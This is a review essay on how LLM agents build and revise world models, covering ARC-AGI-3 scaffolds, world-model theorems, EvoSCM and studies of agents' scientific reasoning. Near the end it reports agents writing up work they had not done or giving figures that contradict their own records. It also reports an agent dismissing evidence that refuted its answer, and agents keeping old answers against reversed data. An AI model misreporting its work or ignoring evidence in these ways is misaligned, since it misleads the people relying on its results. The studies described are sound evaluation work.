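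Each version also played each game only once per setting, and some scores varied widely. With gpt-5.5 at extra-high effort, the replay version scored 4.76 on a game where the text version scored 90.56 and the simplification version scored 100. In the other settings, the replay version scored between 47.62 and 100 on that game. A score of 100 here would have raised its average by 3.8 points, more than its lead over the text version in that setting.

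Rodionov calls this "tunnel vision". In another run, which he discarded after a computer restarted, the replay agent used 1,008 actions on a level that people complete in 61. Replay checks evidently don't prevent this, because a program can reproduce every frame so far and still omit what the agent has to do to win, and more attempts of the same kind will only confirm the program.

To address this, he added a prompt that interrupts the agent when it loses an attempt after taking more than 50 further actions on a level. The agent must then say what evidence it has overlooked and come up with a new hypothesis and a different plan. The score with gpt-5.5 at extra-high effort rose from 74.8 to 82.0. This is only weak evidence that the prompt helped, because the new version also had a faster game client and a single game could account for about half of the rise.

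Game scores are also an indirect measure of how well an agent has modelled the game. Rodionov cites an analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, in which some agents completed an early level without learning a rule that carried over to later ones. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) uses a more direct test. The agent explores an environment freely and only then learns what goal it has to reach, with no chance to restart.

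### One model, two scores

Newer models have come close to solving ARC-AGI-3, including its unpublished games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on unpublished games with the standard scaffold and 99.9 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at 100 per cent on 17 November, also with the adapted scaffold. With the standard scaffold, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

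With the standard scaffold, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write from one action to the next. The adapted scaffold preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

The gap of about 30 points therefore shows that a scaffold can greatly affect a fixed model's performance, and that the notes GPT-6.2 Astra writes for itself leave out information it needs. An agent that reads only its notes has to reconstruct why it believed each rule and which alternatives it had ruled out. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have been affected even more. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 7.8 per cent with the official scaffold, which discarded its reasoning after each action.

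The gap does not show that the adapted scaffold supplies the understanding. As ARC Prize describes them, neither scaffold gives the model rules, requires a simulator or checks its predictions. The gap also doesn't separate the effect of preserving reasoning from that of condensing the conversation, and it doesn't measure the effect of replay checks. It may still help explain Rodionov's results, because his agents normally played a whole game in one continuing conversation, so even the text version could use that conversation as well as its written description.

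A purpose-built system may matter more for weaker models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56 per cent with a system that runs offline and so cannot use the leading companies' models.

ARC Prize also examined GPT-6 Astra's notes and found "compact symbolic world models" that expressed a game's mechanics as logical rules in the model's own shorthand. The notes from one game, quoted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), recorded the orientation of a hub, the lengths of several mechanisms and the control for each operation. Notes like these can meet the first two requirements for a world model if the LLM applies the rules consistently. They fail visibly only if the LLM compares its predictions with the results. Marcus, who has long argued for symbolic models, welcomes the finding but says it is unknown how robust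 the ability is.

In *OPINE-World* (2026), an agent for the same benchmark uses both text and code. It keeps partly understood mechanics and possible goals in text, uncertain facts as probabilities, and the game's rules as a program it uses for planning. This lets the agent record a suspicion before it knows enough to write the rule as code.

### The model inside an agent that never wrote one

An agent that succeeds without an explicit model may still have an implicit one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this must be so under certain conditions. The environment has to meet four of them:

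- It has a finite number of states and at least two actions.
- The agent can see the whole state.
- Every state is reachable from every other.
- The probabilities that govern what each action does never change.

For every goal that is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and a perfect agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The proof also assumes that the agent doesn't act at random.

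Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate P̂ purely from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The method offers the agent choices between incompatible goals. Suppose that uploading a large file whole succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The agent can press a left key and then aim for more than k successes in 50 uploads, or press a right key and aim for k or fewer. A perfect agent presses left when k is below 45 and right when k is 45 or more. Dividing this switching point by 50 gives the success probability, 0.9. The agent needs information equivalent to this probability to choose well, even if it has never stated it.

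With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.11, and it shrinks as n grows. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound is 0.007, nearly seven times the probability, so a competent agent can remain ignorant of rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only has to reach its goals with its next action need not have learned any model of the environment.

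They tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Two of the conditions don't hold for most LLM agents, which choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to both cases, provided δ is below one half. The paper also shows that choices between only two sequences are enough when the agent doesn't act at random and its environment is fully visible.

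He notes, however, that his theorem holds even in a world where every state looks the same, because the test goals concern the true state, and the agent can achieve them without knowing it has done so. If the goals concern only what the agent can observe, the agent need not have learned how the hidden state works. This limitation affects the coding agent, which can't see directly whether its token has expired.

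The two theorems make it less surprising that Rodionov's text version did so well. An agent that can pursue a wide range of long goals in an environment has learned to predict that environment, even if no one asked it to write a simulator. Writing the model down then helps by making it easier to check and repair. Neither theorem applies directly to an agent that wins a few ARC-AGI-3 games, because it has only been shown to reach the goals of those games.

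The theorem also makes precise how a false belief harms an agent's performance. An agent convinced of the 10 MB limit will do badly at goals such as sending a 40 MB file to the server in one piece, but its overall results can still be excellent if it never faces such a goal.

Richens and colleagues stress that they prove the agent's behaviour contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their theorem also assumes that probabilities never change, which rules out the raised upload limit, so it does not show how quickly an agent's implicit model would follow a change in the world.

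The method could still help test whether an agent has revised a belief. If the agent chooses sensibly given what it believes, its answers to the same questions reveal the model it acts on, even if that model is false. An experimenter could offer the coding agent a series of choices about large uploads before and after it learns about the token, and see whether the switching point moves. This would measure the belief that guides its actions without relying on its notes or on what it says it believes.

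## Replacing one explanation with another in scientific work

A failed prediction shows that something in an explanation is wrong, but rarely which part. Suppose the coding agent's notes list an upload limit of 10 MB and a 40 MB upload succeeds. The agent could raise the limit, add a condition to it, or drop the idea that file size caused the original failure.

### How much of an explanation to change

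Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, describe a system that lets an agent edit its explanation at several depths. Each explanation is a structural causal model, a set of equations that calculate each variable from its causes. The agent can adjust a number in an equation, change the equation's form, add or remove a hidden variable, or add or remove a causal link. In the upload case, the options look like this:

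| Change | New belief | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust a parameter | The limit is 50 MB | A 30 MB file fails |
| Repair the mechanism | The 10 MB limit applies only to the free plan | A 40 MB file uploads on the free plan |
| Adopt a rival explanation | An expired token caused the failure | The 12 MB file fails again with a valid token |

EvoSCM's agent makes the smallest change that accounts for the evidence, and changes variables or links only when adjusting the equations is not enough. This is the AGM idea of minimal change, and its risk is that an agent can keep a wrong explanation by making one small repair after another. If a 30 MB upload fails after the 40 MB one succeeded, no fixed limit fits both results, but the agent can still decide that the limit is lower at busy times.

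In one simulated world, EvoSCM's agent had to discover how two bodies attract each other. By round 9 it believed that the acceleration was proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance between them. By round 30 it had added a factor that weakened the force at longer distances, and by round 59 a correction for very short ones. The final law was right, but both changes repaired the agent's explanation rather than replacing it, since the agent believed throughout that the force depended on distance.

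### When every candidate is wrong

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) describes an agent that keeps several explanations and chooses the experiment on which their predictions differ most. This method is efficient if one of the explanations is right, but it can hide the fact that none of them is.

Suppose the coding agent's uploads are failing because its token has expired, but the agent is considering only file-size limits of 10, 20 and 50 MB. Files of 15 and 30 MB would distinguish between these limits, so the agent tries those. Both uploads fail, which favours the 10 MB limit. A 1 MB file should upload under any of the three limits, so the agent has no reason to try one, although that upload would also fail and refute all three.

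In *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a simple case with two possible experiments. The current theory predicts that results of the first will centre on an unknown value θ and results of the second on zero. It is right about the first, but results of the second actually centre on a nonzero value. The paper proves that an agent that always picks the experiment expected to reveal most about θ will run the first one forever and never discover the error.

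A language model can propose new explanations, but it may not propose the right one. *HypoSpace* (2025) reports that models mostly propose explanations that fit the data, but cover a smaller share of the possible explanations as their number grows. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws, attributes some failed runs to agents that never considered the right class of hypothesis.

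Ma and colleagues' system proposes each addition to the theory together with an experiment that the current theory would struggle to explain. It then calculates

E = ∏ q(yₛ) / max_θ ∏ p_θ(yₛ)

where q(yₛ) is the probability that the alternative gave to result yₛ in advance, and p_θ(yₛ) is the probability under the current theory with parameter θ. The theory gets the benefit of its best θ, but must use the same θ for every result. One size limit can explain a failed 5 MB upload and another can explain a successful 8 MB upload, but no single limit explains both.

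The system rejects the theory when E reaches a threshold. The first threshold is 40 and the next is 120, to keep the overall risk of rejecting a correct theory below 5 per cent.

Ma and colleagues tested this on 400 simulated systems, allowing up to 32 experiments on each. Their method found the exact missing mechanism in 89.5 per cent of cases, compared with 79.5 per cent for a version that chose additions and experiments separately, 76.3 per cent for LLM-AutoSciLab, and 57.8 per cent for a method based only on disagreement among candidates.

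For another 200 systems, the researchers left the true mechanism off the list of possible additions. In 88 per cent of these cases, the agent reported that nothing on the list was enough, and in 5.5 per cent it endorsed a wrong explanation. Rejecting a theory without adopting a replacement is a contraction, but someone still has to think of the missing mechanism, because the researchers wrote the list.

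### What agents did in 25,000 runs

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined whether agents revise their explanations. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required following a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation. Others required testing hypotheses, such as identifying the ions in a solution or working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B with one of two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single text. In structured tool calling, it calls tools through a dedicated interface.

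To study the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn a sample of the ReAct records into graphs. It labelled each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and judgement, and linked each one to those it bore on. A program then searched the graphs for patterns.

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a hypothesis | 71% |
| The agent ignored at least one piece of evidence | 68% |
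| The agent left a hypothesis untested | 53% |
| A refutation led the agent to revise a hypothesis | 26% |
| Several independent tests bore on one hypothesis | 7% |

In one run, Claude suspected that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester. It simulated the ester's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had three. It wrote that the compound wasn't an isopropyl ester. Two messages later, it attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

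The percentages in the table need careful reading. The 71 per cent includes runs in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and needed no revision. The 26 per cent is a share of all runs, including those in which nothing was refuted, so it doesn't mean that agents ignored three refutations in four. Claude revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 41 per cent of its runs, GPT-4o in 21 per cent and GPT-OSS in 13 per cent. Claude left a contradiction unresolved in 23 per cent. (The text of the same appendix gives much lower revision rates, 4 per cent for Claude and 1 per cent for GPT-4o, but the higher ones match the headline result.)

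The figure for ignored evidence is probably too high. Every tool response counted as evidence, even the response to a command that wrote a file. Claude labelled the records under instructions to leave out any link it was unsure of, and it read them in windows of 20 messages, so it could miss evidence that an agent used much later. This may be why the rate was highest in the procedural domains (82 per cent) and lowest in those that required testing hypotheses (60 per cent). Experts agreed with 95.7 per cent of the labels in 25 runs, but they seem to have reviewed Claude's existing labels, which is a weak check for missing links.

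### How much the scaffold mattered

Ríos-García and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of which runs succeeded. The language model's reasoning ability, estimated from separate test questions, accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance. The domain and difficulty of the task accounted for 30.1 per cent, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5 per cent. They conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the way agents reason.

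That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The variance figures measure task success, and an agent can succeed at a task without revising its beliefs. Neither scaffold kept an explicit record of what the agent believed. Both added each message to a running history and cut older tool results to 100 characters when the history outgrew the context window. The 1.5 per cent figure therefore comes from comparing two simple scaffolds, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test more elaborate designs.

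The average also hides a large effect on one of the language models. On a task that involved building a catalyst surface, GPT-OSS scored zero with ReAct and 100 per cent with structured tool calling, while Claude scored 100 per cent with both. This is probably because GPT-OSS often produced badly formatted output. The statistical model had no term for a scaffold that helps one language model more than another.

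In a further experiment, the researchers started agents partway through a task by replaying steps from an earlier run. When they replayed nearly all of a failed run, agents in two of the hypothesis-testing domains succeeded at most 12 per cent of the time. The researchers infer that mistaken reasoning in the context window strongly anchors an agent. That seems likely, although in the ion task the replayed steps would also have used up some of a limited sample, which may have contributed to the failures.

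### A registry of hypotheses

Explicit records of scientific beliefs are older than LLM agents. King (2026) reports in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that the robot scientist Adam, which studied yeast genes in the 2000s, stored rival hypotheses as logical statements. Adam chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, then revised the probability of each.

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, give an LLM agent a similar record, which they call the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol:

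1. Propose. The agent registers a hypothesis, an observation it predicts, and a starting probability with a reason.
2. Attach evidence. After a test, the agent attaches the result to the hypothesis and states a new probability. The software accepts the change only if the agent certifies that the result is trustworthy.
3. Judge. The agent can mark a hypothesis "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and "refuted" only at 0.2 or less. It marks hypotheses it cannot test further as "dormant".
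4. Develop. The agent can refine or merge hypotheses, but only those with evidence attached or a verdict.

A permanent log links every change of probability to the evidence behind it. The agent estimates the new probabilities itself, without applying Bayes' rule.

In one task, the agent had to explain a simulation model's predictions of how two kinds of metal atom arrange themselves in a family of crystals. It gave an explanation based on the atoms' electronic states a probability of 0.50, then lowered this to 0.14 after testing. A refined version started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18. The agent then tried other explanations, and its final rule relied mainly on differences in electric charge. The log records which result led the agent to drop each explanation.

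Takahara and Mizoguchi compared the protocol with an ordinary planning agent on a similar task, running each three times with GPT-5.5. The planning agent spent 83 per cent of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agent using the protocol followed evidence with a belief update 78 per cent of the time. A difference of this kind was almost inevitable, because attaching evidence that changed a probability automatically counted as a belief update, and the planning agent had no tool for recording a probability. The study did not compare the quality of the two agents' answers.

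In the log, the agent never overturned a hypothesis that started above 0.7, which may be a weakness. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that these hypotheses may have deserved their high probabilities, or the agent may not have tested them severely enough. Merged hypotheses started at 0.81 on average, which already meets the threshold for support.

Weaker models used the protocol poorly. In one of GPT-4.1's three runs, the agent registered three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached a result to any hypothesis. Takahara and Mizoguchi agree with Ríos-García and colleagues that the base model matters most. Their protocol makes an agent's revisions easier to inspect, but they have not shown that it improves those revisions.

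### Rival models that make exact predictions

EvoSCM offers a stronger challenge to the finding that scaffolds matter little, because its researchers measured whether the agents' explanations were right. The agent normally keeps six causal models and repeats four steps:

1. It interprets the results so far under each model.
2. It picks an experiment on which the models disagree and records each model's prediction before running it.
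3. It compares the predictions with the result and writes down what each model failed to explain.
4. It edits the models, then discards any edited version that is inconsistent or contradicts earlier results.

The table shows how agents performed on DiscoverPhysics with and without EvoSCM. The explanation score measures how well an agent described the hidden law.

| | Explanation score | Successful runs |
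|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with EvoSCM | 65.3% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with EvoSCM | 75.1% | 56.4% |

Adding EvoSCM raised GPT-5.4's explanation score by 25.5 points, more than twice the gain from switching to GPT-5.5. The other four methods tested with GPT-5.4, including ReasoningBank, scored below the plain agent. So a scaffold's design can matter a great deal, even if many scaffolds help little.

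The researchers then removed parts of EvoSCM from the GPT-5.5 agent. Limiting the agent to a single causal model lowered its explanation score from 75.1 to 63.3 per cent. Choosing experiments at random lowered it to 47.5, and writing hypotheses as ordinary text lowered it to 48.2, both below the plain agent's 51.6. So keeping a list of rival explanations in words did not help by itself. The benefit came from combining models that make exact predictions, as executable world models do, with experiments chosen to test them. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol stores its hypotheses as text, so this result casts doubt on whether it would improve an agent's conclusions.

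The size of EvoSCM's advantage is uncertain because the plain agent may have been a weak comparison. *DiscoverPhysics* reports a pass rate of 64 per cent for GPT-5.5 on its eleven main worlds, far above the 7.3 per cent that Zhao and colleagues report for the plain agent, and above their result with EvoSCM. The two studies may have used different worlds, budgets or settings. EvoSCM also raised the share of gene networks that GPT-5.6 Luna recovered exactly, from 18.5 to 77.0 per cent. All these tests took place in simulations.

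EvoSCM can add a hidden variable, such as the state of a token, that none of its six models contained. But it does so after a prediction fails, and it chooses experiments on which the models disagree, so it could miss an error that all six share.

### Answers that outlast their evidence

An agent that reaches a correct conclusion may not have followed the evidence, because it may already have known the answer. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether agents follow the evidence with 18 multiple-choice questions that could be answered from measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Ten were about genes, and others were about matters such as the proportions of different cell types. For each question, they made altered copies of the data. In one kind, they shuffled the rows and columns but kept the evidence intact. In another, they removed the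 evidence for the right answer, and in a third, they reversed the evidence so that it supported a different option. A statistical check confirmed that each edit had the intended effect.

Agents running Claude models answered 95 per cent of the questions correctly with the original data and 83 per cent with no data. When the evidence was missing, they said in only 35 per cent of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84 per cent of those runs they still gave the original answer. In one case, the agent had to choose the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels. It noticed that PECAM1 was missing from the data, then chose PECAM1 because it was "the only option left".

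When the evidence pointed to a different answer, 61 per cent of runs followed it and 30 per cent kept the original answer. Only 41 per cent of runs met Zhang and Li's full standard, which required an agent to answer correctly, change its answer or flag the problem when the evidence disappeared, and follow the evidence when it was reversed.

The question format explains some of this, because an agent that had to pick an option could reasonably fall back on what it knew. Adding an "insufficient data" option more than halved the credit agents received for the original answer once the evidence was gone, and did not reduce accuracy on intact data.

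Keeping the old answer is harder to excuse when the evidence is reversed, because the data then support a specific answer. A biologist might distrust data that contradict a well-known fact, but in most runs where the agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict. To see how much prior knowledge mattered, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks.

| Ten gene tasks, Claude agents | Real names | Coded names |
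|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Met the full standard | 39% | 69% |

The agents could evidently analyse the reversed data, but they often kept their existing beliefs when the analysis contradicted them. Each run started afresh, with no earlier conclusion in the context window or a memory store, so these beliefs came from the model's weights, which a memory system cannot edit.

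The usual scoring methods would not reveal this, because the benchmark compares answers with a fixed key and so penalises an agent that correctly follows reversed evidence. Two language models that judged the agents' work against the same key also penalised such agents. Training on these scores could teach agents to disregard surprising data.

### Open problems and proof checkers

Newer agents still have trouble with research that has no answer key. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions proposed by scientists who had worked on those papers. None of the 135 submissions met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because a submission described work the agent had not done or gave figures that contradicted the agent's own records. In the logs, the agents also checked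 their work too leniently and backtracked too little.

Failing a single item was enough to fail a condition. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the other six agents on none. These gaps suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal, although GPT-6 Astra was also the judge.

AI systems also produced major results in 2026 in mathematics, where feedback can be much more reliable. As King observes, proof establishes a mathematical claim without a physical experiment. A proof checker is a program that tests each step of a formal proof against the rules of logic. If a step fails, the agent has to repair it or try another approach, and it can't dismiss the failure as Claude dismissed the mismatched spectrum. A chemist has no program to confirm that the candidates include the right molecule, and the coding agent has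 none to prompt it to consider the token.
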